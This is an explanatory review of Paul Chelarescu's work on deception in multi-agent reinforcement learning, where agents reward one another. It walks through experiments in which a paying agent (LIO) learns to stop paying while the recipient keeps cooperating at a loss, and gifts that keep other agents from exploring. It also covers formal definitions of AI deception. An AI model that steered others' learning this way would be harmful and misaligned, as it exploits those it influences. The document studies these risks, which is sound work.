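# Paul Chelarescu's account of deception among reinforcement learning agents that reward one another

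## The paper and the setting it assumes

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. In most of this research, the rewards come only from the environment. Around 2020, some researchers began to let agents also reward one another for behaving in certain ways, hoping to make cooperation worthwhile for agents that otherwise compete. But a reward from another agent also changes what the recipient learns, and the sender may use that influence for its own benefit.

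In June 2021 Paul Chelarescu, then a master's student at the University of Edinburgh, published a short research review about this risk. He argues that an agent that learns from rewards given by other agents may adopt behaviour against its own interest without detecting the deception. He begins with definitions, examines five main papers for signs of the danger, and poses five open questions. He then discusses nine assumptions that researchers could vary, such as whether agents can choose their partners or whether a central controller trains them.

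The review contains no theorems or experiments. Chelarescu writes the games and reward functions in mathematical notation but defines deception only in words, so his definitions can't be used to compute whether one agent has deceived another. His master's thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), reports experiments on a related harm in small games. It also explains the shared background more plainly than the review does.

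### Policies, returns and Markov games

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. Usually the rule gives each available action a probability. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_i = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{i,t}$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward of agent i at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, the default in the experiments in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), a reward a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. Each agent learns by changing its policy in whatever direction raises its expected return.

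A Markov game, or stochastic game, extends this to several agents. At each step the game is in some state, and each agent has its own partial view of it. All the agents act at once. Their joint action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives a reward from its own reward function, which may depend on what everyone did. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) still uses almost the same definition.

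The learning objective in the thesis is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each agent does as well as it can given the policies of the others. Such an equilibrium need not be good for the group, and much of the research that Chelarescu draws on starts from equilibria that are bad for everyone.

Other learners also break an assumption behind most single-agent methods. Under this assumption, called the Markov property, the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Lupu and Precup (2020) explain in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that when several agents learn together, future states and rewards depend on the whole training history of every other agent, and only publishing each agent's internal state would restore the property. An action that brought a high reward earlier can now bring a low one because another agent has changed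 its policy, although the rules of the game are the same. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) treat non-stationarity as one of the field's major challenges in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that Chelarescu cites and that his two thesis supervisors co-wrote.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a later survey, emphasises that the change comes from the structured learning of the other agents. An agent therefore cannot average it away as noise. This matters for Chelarescu's subject because an agent with a good model of how its neighbour learns can steer that learning.

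### Games with mixed motives

Multi-agent games fall into three classes. In a cooperative game, all agents share the same reward. In a competitive game, at least in the strict zero-sum sense used in the thesis, one agent's gain is the others' loss. In a mixed-motive game, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

Chelarescu set both the review and the thesis in mixed-motive games. In the thesis, he explains that these games are of much greater interest for real applications. His example is climate policy, where countries gain from joint restraint but each has a reason to leave that restraint to the others. Mixed-motive games also fit the subject because rewarding another agent for cooperation, and abusing such rewards, both require some common interest and some conflict. Two agents that share one reward cannot gain at each other's expense,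 and a two-player zero-sum game offers no joint gain to encourage through rewards.

The standard model of that mixture is the social dilemma. In its simplest form two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Four payoffs describe the game:

- R, the reward to each player when both cooperate
- P, the punishment to each when both defect
- S, the "sucker" payoff to a cooperator whose partner defects
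- T, the temptation payoff to a defector whose partner cooperates

Chelarescu takes from Leibo and colleagues the conditions under which such a game is a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation has to yield a higher payoff than mutual defection (R > P) and than being exploited (R > S). It also has to yield more than the average of the temptation and sucker payoffs, so R > (T+S)/2, which rules out games in which the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Finally, the players need at least one motive to defect, which Leibo and colleagues call greed when T > R and fear when P > S.

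The thesis illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, using these payoffs (the row player's comes first):

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

So R = 3, T = 4, S = 0 and P = 1. The first two conditions hold because 3 is greater than both 1 and 0. The average of T and S is 2, which is below 3. Greed is present because 4 > 3, and fear is present because 1 > 0. Whatever the partner does, a player gets one more point by defecting. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating. Other dilemmas have only one of these motives, such as greed in Chicken or fear in the Stag Hunt.

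Leibo and colleagues objected that a single choice is a poor model of most conflicts, because cooperation in real dilemmas is a matter of behavior over time, it comes in degrees, and each side can react to what the other is starting to do. They therefore defined the sequential social dilemma, the setting Chelarescu adopts. It consists of a Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. To check a game, a researcher takes policies from the two sets, plays them against each other in every pairing from some state, and enters the long-run payoffs in a two-by-two table. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the table satisfies the inequalities above for some states.

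Under this definition, the researcher has to decide which policies count as defection. In Gathering, a game in which two players collect apples and can knock each other out with a beam, Leibo and colleagues sorted policies by how often the agents fired the beam. They used one threshold for cooperation and another for defection, so a policy between the two belongs to neither set. Reducing a game to a payoff table also loses information. Gathering and a hunting game, Wolfpack, both reduced to a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet they found a factor that encouraged cooperation in one and discouraged it in the other.

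The review gives only this two-player definition, although it names Harvest and Cleanup as examples, and those games usually have more players. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) is a better reference for them. It compares the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators changes. Universal cooperation must give a higher payoff than universal defection, and a higher payoff than cooperating while everyone else defects. Defection must give a higher payoff than cooperation either when few others cooperate (fear) or when many do (greed). This definition has no counterpart to the two-player condition about taking turns.

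### Harvest, Cleanup and Escape Room

Harvest, one of three games that recur in this research, comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Agents move around a grid and get 1 point for each apple they collect. Apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and if the agents strip a patch bare, nothing grows back there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Each agent therefore gains by picking quickly, even though the group would do better if agents held back. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps.

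An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, but groups at first did not. Perolat and colleagues found that agents in groups collected many apples while they still moved at random, but that as they became skilled pickers, their harvest per episode fell to less than half of what it was at the start of training. The harvest recovered only when the agents began firing at one another, which left fewer of them picking at any one time.

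In Cleanup, which Hughes and colleagues introduced, agents instead have to produce the shared resource. Each apple is again worth 1 point, but the apples grow in a field whose water supply slowly fills with waste. As the waste builds up, the apples grow more slowly, and beyond a certain level they stop growing. Every episode starts just past that level, so some agent must clean before any apples grow. The waste lies away from the apples, so an agent can't collect apples while it cleans. Each agent does best by staying in the field while others clean, but if they all stay there, none of them gets any apples.

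Escape Room is a much smaller game, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) designed in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* to show why agents might need to reward one another. Each agent can be at the start, the lever or the door. An agent that leaves through the open door gets 10 points and ends the game, but the door opens only while a set number of other agents pull the lever, and each of them loses 1 point. An agent that moves when too few are at the lever also loses 1 point, while one that stays put loses nothing. In the two-player version, the best joint result is 9, with 10 for one agent and −1 for the other. Agents that learned independently never found this solution and either stayed at the start or both went to the closed door.

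Chelarescu's thesis classes Escape Room as a sequential social dilemma, but on the most obvious reading the two-player game fails the inequalities. If pulling the lever counts as cooperation and going to the door as defection, and both agents move once, then two agents at the lever get −1 each, and so do two at the door, so R is not greater than P. The average of T and S is 4.5, far above R. The agents need to divide the labour, with one taking a loss and the other getting the whole prize. That makes the game a very clear case for letting agents reward each other, since otherwise the agent at the lever only loses.

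### What Chelarescu means by social learning

Chelarescu uses "social learning" to mean multi-agent reinforcement learning in which agents can change one another's reward functions. In his thesis, he describes the agents as learning both from the environment's rewards and from rewards that other agents send to influence their behaviour. An incentive here is a reward that one agent (the giver) sends to another (the recipient).

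Chelarescu uses "social learning" in an unusual sense. In the study of animals and in most machine learning, it means learning by watching others, as when a fish finds food by noticing where other fish gather. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) use it this way in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their novices shared an environment with experts who had no incentive to teach, and had to learn useful behaviour by watching. The experts could change what a novice knew about the world, but not what it was rewarded for. Clearer names for Chelarescu's topic are "peer rewarding", used by Lupu and Precup, and "peer incentivization", used by Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*.

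The formal change to the Markov game is small. Yang and colleagues write the total reward of a recipient j at each step as

$$r_j^{\text{total}} = r_j^{\text{env}} + \sum_{i \neq j} r_{i \to j}$$

where $r_j^{\text{env}}$ is the environmental reward, the part that comes from the game itself, and $r_{i \to j}$ is the incentive from agent i to agent j. A giver sets its incentive according to its own observation and the actions of the others. The recipient then learns in the ordinary way, with the total in place of the environmental reward. It learns from the sum, so a point from another agent shapes its policy exactly as a point from the game would.

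In the two-player Escape Room, if one agent sends the other 2 points for pulling the lever, the recipient's total for that action rises from −1 to +1, which is more than the 0 it gets for staying put. The giver leaves with 10, or 8 if the incentive comes out of its own reward, and both are better off than if neither had moved. If every payoff in the game is tripled, the dilemma inequalities still hold, but pulling the lever now gives −3, so the same 2 points are no longer enough. Altmann and colleagues saw this kind of failure in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents trained with LIO, the algorithm of Yang and colleagues, cooperated under the original payoffs but not reliably after a simple rescaling that left the dilemma intact.

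Chelarescu gives several reasons for wanting such methods despite the danger. The main one is that an incentive can make agents cooperate by removing the advantage of defecting, with no prior contract between them. Another is that agents that can influence one another directly need no central controller to coordinate their training, which should make large systems easier to build. Yang and colleagues add that self-interested parties may refuse to train on a common reward. The basic form of LIO is not fully decentralized, however, because it assumes that each giver knows the recipient's policy parameters and how they update. A fully decentralized version, in which givers estimate those parameters, also solved Escape Room but learned more slowly.

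His remaining reason, safer exploration, is the weakest. Trial and error can be dangerous, and Chelarescu suggests that agents could learn from the experience of others to avoid unsafe states. But that is ordinary social learning by observation, which needs no incentives. He also suggests that agents could reward one another for avoiding unsafe actions. The reward channel allows this, but it equally allows rewards for taking unsafe actions. Lupu and Precup propose, as one use of peer rewards, that an agent could reward another for visiting a state that the giver suspects may be unsafe. The giver would then get the information while the recipient took the risk.

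## How paying another agent can turn into exploitation

A payment from one agent to another changes the recipient's behaviour because the recipient learns from it. For the same reason, a recipient that has learned to cooperate for pay may keep cooperating for some time after the pay stops. The LIO algorithm of Yang and colleagues helps show how a giver could exploit this, because it specifies exactly what the giver maximises, and that does not include the recipient's welfare.

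### How LIO learns what to pay

Besides its policy, a LIO agent has a separate incentive function, a small neural network that sets payments to the other agents based on what the giver observes and what they do. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode with their current policies and incentive functions.
2. Each recipient updates its policy to raise its total reward, payments included.
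3. The agents play a second episode with the updated policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to raise its own environmental return in the second episode, minus a charge for what it paid out in the first.

The second episode is necessary because a payment does nothing for the giver until the recipient has learned from it. To find out whether a slightly larger payment would have helped, LIO uses the chain rule. Let $\eta_i$ be the parameters of giver i's incentive function, $\hat{\theta}_j$ the updated policy parameters of recipient j, and $J_i$ the giver's environmental return in the second episode. Then

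$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\nabla_{\eta_i} \hat{\theta}_j\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\hat{\theta}_j} J_i$$

The first factor is the effect of the payment on the recipient's policy, and the second is the effect of that policy on the giver's return. Neither factor includes the recipient's own return. If two payments produce the same behaviour, the giver does equally well in the game with either, but the smaller one is better for the giver overall because it is charged less for giving it.

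A coefficient sets the size of that charge, and Yang and colleagues found that training is sensitive to it. If the coefficient is too high, payments fall to zero before either agent has learned what effect the payments have, and if it is zero, nothing discourages useless payments. Yang and colleagues set it to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 in Escape Room and 0.0001 in Cleanup. Payments can't be negative, and recipients can't refuse them.

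### What happens when the payment stops

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Yang and colleagues use, two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each. If only one player cooperates, it gets −3 and the defector gets 0. Cooperating therefore costs a player exactly 1, whatever the other does. If $\eta_C$ and $\eta_D$ are the payments a recipient gets for cooperating and defecting, its probability of cooperating changes at each update by an amount proportional to

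$$\eta_C - \eta_D - 1$$

So the recipient moves towards cooperation only when the payment for cooperating, $\eta_C$, exceeds the payment for defecting, $\eta_D$, by more than 1. The recipient's cooperation is worth 2 to the giver, again whatever the giver does, so each of the giver's updates raises $\eta_C$ and lowers $\eta_D$. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that two LIO agents end up cooperating with each other, though the proof leaves out the cost of giving.

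Now suppose that the giver defects and pays the recipient 1.5 for cooperating, out of its own reward:

| | Recipient | Giver |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect, no payment | −2 | −2 |
| Recipient cooperates, giver defects and pays 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Recipient cooperates, giver defects and pays nothing | −3 | 0 |

The deal leaves each agent 0.5 points per round better off than mutual defection. If the payment stops while the recipient still cooperates, the recipient is 1 point per round worse off than under mutual defection and the giver is 2 points better off. After 100 paid rounds the recipient is 50 points better off, so it loses overall from accepting the deal only if it then cooperates unpaid for more than 50 rounds.

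Whether the recipient cooperates unpaid for that long depends on how it learns. Without payment, the expression above equals −1, a push towards defection twice as strong as the +0.5 push towards cooperation that the payment provided. An agent that followed this update exactly would stop cooperating faster than it started. Practical learners can be much slower. LIO's policies use the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities and makes the learning signal proportional to θ(1 − θ), where θ is the probability of cooperating. The signal is about 25 times weaker at θ = 0.99 than at θ = 0.5. An agent that learns from experience also has to defect occasionally to discover that defecting has become better. The recipient's loss is therefore temporary if it keeps exploring, but can last indefinitely if it has stopped.

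### LIO paired with an ordinary learner

Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The learner ended up cooperating while the LIO agent defected, for a joint reward near −3. This may have been exploitation, but that depends on how much the LIO agent paid the learner, which can't be determined from the joint reward. Any payment above 1 would have left the learner better off than under mutual defection, and LIO could pay up to 3. Giving rewards did not reduce the LIO agent's own reward in these runs, so it had no reason to cut its payments.

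An experiment in the paper's appendix is better evidence. It uses an asymmetric Escape Room in which only the first agent can leave through the door, which earns it 10 points, and only the second can pull the lever, which loses it 1 point. When both were ordinary learners, the second learned to stay put and got 0. When the first was a LIO agent, it came close to the full 10 points, while the second averaged between −1 and 0 even with the payments included, which was worse than it did without them. Yang and colleagues explain that the second agent learned to pull the lever early in training. It then explored less, and may have kept pulling even when the payments no longer made up for the lost point.

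In Yang and colleagues' main experiments, however, payments continued. At the end of training in the ordinary Escape Room, agents that pulled the lever were still paid, and in Cleanup the apple collectors still paid the cleaners. Yang and colleagues link this to exploration. A recipient that keeps trying other actions may drift away from cooperating, which gives the giver a reason to keep paying. In the two-player Escape Room, they made agents choose at random at least 10% of the time. But a payment above zero isn't necessarily above 1, so continued payment doesn't by itself rule out a loss.

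The LIO paper ends with a warning that it remains open "how to prevent an agent from misusing the incentive function to exploit others". Chelărescu builds his case on this warning in his research review, *Deception in Social Learning* (2021). His summary of the LIO paper doesn't mention the asymmetric Escape Room, which would have supported his case better.

### Gifts that die out

Lupu and Precup tested a simpler kind of payment in Harvest, the game in which overpicking destroys the apple supply. Each of ten agents could fire a "gifting beam" that split 1 point among all the agents in range. They compared three ways of funding the gifts:

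- Zero-sum: the giver loses 1 point for each gift.
- Fixed budget: each agent has 40 points per episode that it can only give away.
- Replenishable budget: an agent gains 1 point to give away for every 2 apples it collects.

The harvest collapsed between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500 under both budget rules, as it did for agents that couldn't give. Zero-sum agents had only a brief dip and reached their best harvest around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

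Much of this advantage had little to do with generosity. Early in training the agents often acted at random, so zero-sum agents sometimes gave by accident and lost a point if anyone was in range. Lupu and Precup believe that the agents learned to knock others out of the game to avoid these losses. They were already good at it when the apples ran short and the group needed fewer pickers. Gifts probably also encouraged some restraint. When Lupu and Precup switched off both beams, agents trained with zero-sum gifts picked more sustainably than the others for part of training, but they too eventually became greedy.

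By the end of training, agents under all three rules had practically stopped giving. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) proved why this should happen in a game played only once. If everyone else's choices stay the same, an agent that gives away g points has g fewer, so giving nothing is always better. In a repeated game, another agent can make its behaviour depend on receiving a gift, so giving may be worthwhile.

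Wang and colleagues see the disappearance of gifts as an advantage in the games they study. One is the Stag Hunt, in which two players get 2 each for hunting together, 1 for foraging, and a loss for hunting alone. Early gifts make hunting less risky. Once both players hunt, neither gains by going back to foraging, so the gifts can stop without harming anyone. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) shows more generally that a payer can steer certain learners to a pure Nash equilibrium, where each player settles on one action, while its average payment shrinks towards zero. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium, so a recipient that keeps cooperating after the payments end earns less each round than it would by defecting.

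The Harvest study is weak evidence about exploitation through payments. The agents couldn't tell one another apart, and a gift went to everyone in range, so no agent could buy the cooperation of a particular neighbour and then stop paying. Lupu and Precup were concerned about givers being exploited by "cheaters" that accept gifts and never give any in return.

### Chelărescu's measurements

In his thesis, Chelărescu proposed a way to measure the harm. He trained agents on the same game twice, once with LIO and once as independent learners that cannot pay each other. The exploitation of agent i in episode t is

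$$e_t^i = \max\left(0,\; G_t^{i,\,\text{alone}} - G_t^{i,\,\text{LIO}}\right)$$

where G is the agent's return, and the LIO return includes the incentives it received. A fair incentive, in his terms, is at least as large as what the recipient gives up by cooperating.

The original Escape Room was unsuitable for measuring exploitation. Independent learners both went to the closed door and lost 1 point each, because the door had sometimes been open during exploration and was then worth 10. An agent that pulls the lever without being paid also loses 1 point, so the metric would record no exploitation. Chelărescu therefore cut the value of the door to 1.1. Independent learners then learned to stay at the start, where they got 0. With two LIO agents, one collected the reward at the door, while the other kept pulling the lever after the payments had stopped and ended below 0.

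Chelarescu then gave the agents an extra action that rejects incoming incentives, though the sender still loses points for sending them. This ended both exploitation and cooperation, and both agents finished at the starting position with 0 points, probably because givers lost points to random rejections during exploration that taught the recipients nothing.

Rejecting payments is also poorly matched to the problem. LIO's payments are never negative, so rejecting one can't raise the recipient's immediate reward. Any benefit would come many episodes later, through a policy that depends less on payments, and ordinary learning gives no credit for effects that distant. Once a giver has stopped paying, there is nothing left to reject, and the recipient instead needs to stop pulling the lever. Chelărescu's proposal for future work is more promising. The recipient would use a two-step calculation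 like LIO's to work out how accepting a payment will change its later behaviour.

In Cleanup, the agent collecting apples paid the cleaner so much that it ended at about −60, while the cleaner got +100. Independent learners got about +5 each. When the collector tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped cleaning, unlike the recipient in Escape Room, which did not respond to a pay cut.

### How far the measurements can be trusted

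The modified Escape Room allows only a narrow range of fair payments. When the agents cooperate, the one at the door earns 1.1 and the one at the lever loses 1, for a joint gain of 0.1. The lever agent needs a payment of at least 1 to do as well as it would by staying at the start, and the door agent loses if it pays more than 1.1. LIO can choose any payment from 0 to 2, so only 5% of its range leaves neither agent worse off. With the original door, any payment above 1, up to the cap of 2, would leave both better off.

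The smaller prize probably also helps explain why payments stopped in the thesis but continued in the original experiments. If the recipient leaves the lever, the giver loses a chance at 10 points in the original room but only 1.1 in the thesis's, while keeping the recipient there takes the same reward in both. The experiment shows that LIO can exploit a recipient, but it provides little evidence of how often this would happen in games where cooperation is more valuable. The thesis also doesn't state the number of training runs, so it isn't clear how reliably the result recurs.

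The Cleanup result may be largely due to one parameter setting. Chelărescu kept LIO's defaults, which in Cleanup penalise an agent by only 0.0001 of the amount it gives. An agent trained this way has almost no reason to give less, yet the thesis subtracts the full amount from its return. Fair payments were possible, because the pair earned 40 points together, against about 10 for two independent learners. If the collector had paid between 65 and 95 points less for the same work, both agents would have got at least 5.

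The metric has two weaknesses. First, it depends on how well the independent learners do. This is why it shows no exploitation in the original Escape Room, even though an unpaid agent at the lever loses 1 point there too compared with staying at the start. Second, the formula replaces negative values with zero, so random variation doesn't cancel out. Two agents with the same average return would still show some exploitation if their scores fluctuated from episode to episode.

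### When withdrawing payment is the best plan

Later theory shows that a payer can gain by deliberately withdrawing payment. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies a payer that knows how a worker learns. The worker mostly picks whichever action has the best total record so far, as several common learning algorithms do. In the paper's example, the worker can do nothing, make a moderate effort that costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, or make a full effort that costs 1/2 and always succeeds. The payer gets 1 for each success and pays the worker a share of it.

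The payer earns 1/3 per round with the best fixed share, but it does better by paying slightly more than 2/3 per success for the first half of the rounds and nothing afterwards. The worker makes a full effort while the pay lasts and builds up a surplus of about 1/6 per round. When the pay stops, the worker drops to a moderate effort, because that action still has a good record, and continues until the surplus is gone. The payer averages 5/12 per round, 25% more than with the best fixed share. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that a plan that makes a fixed payment and then pays nothing is optimal against such learners whenever the work has only two possible outcomes, success and failure.

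The worker in this example ends with about 0, the same as if it had done nothing, so it wouldn't count as exploited under the thesis's metric. Guruganesh and colleagues assume a "no-regret" learner, meaning that any shortfall between its average reward and that of the best single action in hindsight shrinks toward zero over time. Doing nothing never yields less than 0, so over a long enough period the worker can't average much below that. The recipients in the LIO experiments had no such guarantee, and they did fall below 0. In some problems, both sides do better under the changing payments than under the best fixed contract. The payer's advantage shrinks if it doesn't know when the interaction will end, and disappears against a more careful type of learner.

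In work on opponent shaping, where an agent steers another's learning for its own benefit, "exploitation" often means something that the thesis's metric misses. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, warn that agents with this ability readily exploit simpler learners. In their Prisoner's Dilemma tests, which involve no payments, an algorithm called MFOS averaged −0.65 against an ordinary learner, which averaged −1.88. Two ordinary learners playing each other averaged −1.98. The ordinary learner did slightly better against MFOS than against another ordinary learner, so the metric would put its exploitation at zero, although MFOS took nearly all of the gain.

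Zhou and colleagues also trained an agent that returns good or bad treatment in kind. In one run, the agent first cooperated with an ordinary learner, then began to defect once the learner's behaviour had become predictable. The learner responded by defecting more often, and the agent went back to cooperating.

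## What the paper means by deception

If one agent stops rewarding another that keeps cooperating, the second agent loses. Whether the first agent has also deceived the second depends on how deception is defined. In his research review, Chelarescu borrows two general definitions and adds three formulations of his own for agents that can reward one another. His formulations differ on who has to be harmed and whether the deceiver has to know about the harm.

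### The borrowed definitions

Bond and Robinson, in a 1988 article on how deception evolved, define it as a "false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". The deceiver need not intend to deceive, and nobody has to lose by it. Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Acting Deceptively*, adopted the definition for robots because it covers unconscious and unintentional deception. One of their examples is a grasshopper whose colouring makes predators see only rock and moss. They divide deception into five steps: the deceiver selects a false communication and transmits it, and the target receives it, interprets it and acts on the interpretation. A payment can change what a learning agent does even if the agent doesn't interpret it.

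The military strategist Barton Whaley (1982) defines deception as a "distortion of perceived reality", by hiding what is true or showing what is false. His definition mentions neither benefit nor harm. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) explains that computer scientists had to widen the usual notion of deception, both to include machines that have no beliefs and because deception can also benefit the deceived.

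### Chelărescu's own formulations in four cases

Chelărescu describes deception in three ways:

- An agent brings about a cooperative equilibrium that is worse than it could be for the total welfare of the group.
- An agent hides its true intentions, or deliberately convinces others that a sub-optimal strategy is in their best interest.
- An agent leads another to learn policies that it knows are against the other's interest.

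In the LIO paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, one agent can defect and openly pay the other a fair wage of 1.5 for cooperating. Neither misleads the other, and both do better than under mutual defection. The group-welfare formulation still counts this as deception, because their joint reward of −3 is below the −2 they would get by both cooperating.

If the giver stops rewarding the recipient and the recipient keeps cooperating, their joint reward is still −3, because a transfer only moves reward from one agent to the other. Group welfare is therefore the same whether the giver keeps its side of the exchange or not. In the two-player Escape Room, group welfare doesn't reflect the harm to an agent that pulls the lever for nothing while its partner leaves through the door, because their joint reward is 9, the best possible. The other two formulations fit the withdrawn reward better, but only if the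 giver hid a plan to stop or knew that the recipient would lose. In his thesis, Chelărescu explains the withdrawal without assuming either. The giver learns that it can stop rewarding the recipient without losing its cooperation, and stopping raises the giver's own return.

The review's most concrete example is a thought experiment set in Harvest, the apple-picking game. An agent that can give unlimited gifts rewards the others for exploring less, keeps most of the apples and can use them all up. Chelărescu concludes that the deceived agents could lose a great deal of reward. In Lupu and Precup's actual Harvest experiments, agents either drew gifts from a limited budget or lost a point for each one they gave.

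Neither the recipients nor the group need lose while the gifts last. A point from another agent counts as much as a point from an apple, and a single picker that lets the apples grow back may harvest more than many agents that pick them all. The stronger reason to call this deception is that the gifts reduce exploration. An agent that rarely moves doesn't find out how many apples it could have picked, so it can't tell whether the gifts make up for them. This resembles the hiding of the truth that Whaley describes.

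A lie can make everyone better off. Suppose one player in the Stag Hunt signals that it has already set out to hunt when it hasn't. The other player sets out, the first follows, and both get 2 for hunting together instead of 1 for foraging. Bond and Robinson's definition covers this lie, but none of Chelărescu's formulations clearly does.

| | False communication that benefits the sender | Worse for the group | Hidden intentions or bad advice | Knowing harm |
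|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fair wage, paid openly** | No | Yes in the Prisoner's Dilemma, no in Escape Room | No | No |
| **Wage withdrawn** | Only if paying implies a promise to continue | Yes in the Prisoner's Dilemma, no in Escape Room | Only if the giver hid a plan to stop | Only if the giver knew |
| **Gifts in Harvest** | Only if a gift implies that exploring is not worthwhile | Only if the total harvest suffers | Only if the giver hides its plan | Only if the recipients lose and the giver knew |
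| **Lie that helps everyone** | Yes | No | No | No |

### The argument, premise by premise

Chelărescu doesn't number the steps of his argument, but it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents can change one another's rewards.
2. These changes strongly affect what the recipients do.
3. Givers act in their own interest.
4. Recipients can't refuse the rewards or detect their misuse.
5. Deception is therefore a serious risk.

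The first premise describes the setting, and the LIO experiments support the second. The third is standard in mixed-motive games, though Chelărescu is especially worried about a giver that competes with the whole group. He notes that most research on incentives had used agents with identical or very similar policies. The fourth premise is only partly true. LIO recipients can't refuse incentives. But when an incentive stops, the change shows up in the recipient's reward, even though the recipient can't observe why the giver stopped.

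These premises support the conclusion that a self-interested giver may well exploit a recipient that it can shape and that has no power to refuse, leaving the recipient worse off. But none of the premises concerns what the recipient believes. Suppose the giver announces at the start that it will reward the recipient for 100 rounds and then stop. A LIO recipient has no input for such an announcement, so it would learn the same policy and lose just as much after the rewards stopped, even though nobody had misled it. The lie in the Stag Hunt, by contrast, deceives without causing any loss.

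To reach his conclusion, Chelărescu needs the further premise that the giver gains at least partly because the recipient has a false belief, or something that functions like one. His thesis avoids this problem because it defines exploitation only by comparing returns.

### Whether simple learners can believe or intend anything

The main objection to the missing premise is that the agents in these experiments may be too simple for it to be true of them. A basic policy learner is a set of parameters that turn observations into action probabilities. Past payments have made cooperation more probable, but this doesn't require the agent to represent that another payment will come. Training lowered the giver's payments because lower payments raised its return, which doesn't require any intention to mislead.

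The objection is weaker for some agents. Actor-critic learners, which Chelărescu used as the independent agents in his thesis, also learn to predict their future reward. When another agent stops rewarding them, their prediction stays too high until experience corrects it, so they have at least a false expectation.

The giver's behaviour can be compared with a scale that *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adapts from research on animals. The scale distinguishes passive deception, such as camouflage; conditioned deception, a learned trick such as a dog might keep using; and tactical deception, which depends on a belief about how the target will react, as in a poker bluff. An ordinary reinforcement learner that came to cut its payments would fit the conditioned level. A LIO agent is harder to place because it calculates how a payment will change the recipient's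 policy and would pay differently if the recipient learned differently, but it models how the recipient learns rather than what the recipient believes.

Some researchers avoid the problem by defining deception through its effects. In the survey *AI Deception* (2025), a signal is deceptive if the receiver's belief departs from the sender's, the receiver acts rationally on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. The sender need not intend to deceive, but both sides must have beliefs. In *Deception* (2017), Artiga and Paternotte instead require that a deceptive state have the function of causing a misinformative state. LIO's training selects payments because they produce cooperation, whether or not they misinform anyone, so a withdrawn wage probably wouldn't count as deceptive, but gifts whose function was to keep other agents ignorant of the apples might.

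*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a similar behavioural definition is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to show why a system acted as it did.

### Reading belief and intention from behaviour

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, keep belief and intention but define both by what agents do. A structural causal game is a graph of chance events, decisions and rewards, with arrows for what affects what and for what each agent observes. The graph makes it possible to ask how an agent would have acted if it had known something else. Their definitions are:

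- **Belief.** An agent believes a proposition φ if it acts as though it knows φ is true, and would have acted differently had it known φ was false.
- **Intention.** An agent intends to influence a variable if that influence was the reason for its decision. Had the effect already been achieved, it would have decided differently.
- **Deception.** Agent S deceives agent T about φ if S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes φ and φ is false, and S does not believe φ.

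Their main example is a war game. A sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the sender knows which. It either defends or retreats, and the target then decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak sender or sparing a strong one. The sender gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

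In one equilibrium, the sender always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak sender gets a payoff of 2 by defending and 1 by retreating and being attacked. When the target leaves a defending sender alone, it is right 90% of the time. But when the sender is weak, the target treats it as strong and would have attacked had it known the truth. The weak sender defends to prevent an attack and would have retreated if the target were never going to attack, so it deceives the target.

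The definition excludes honest mistakes. A tennis umpire who sincerely calls a ball in when it was out doesn't deceive the player. A submarine also doesn't deceive if it sends the true location of a minefield and noise garbles the message.

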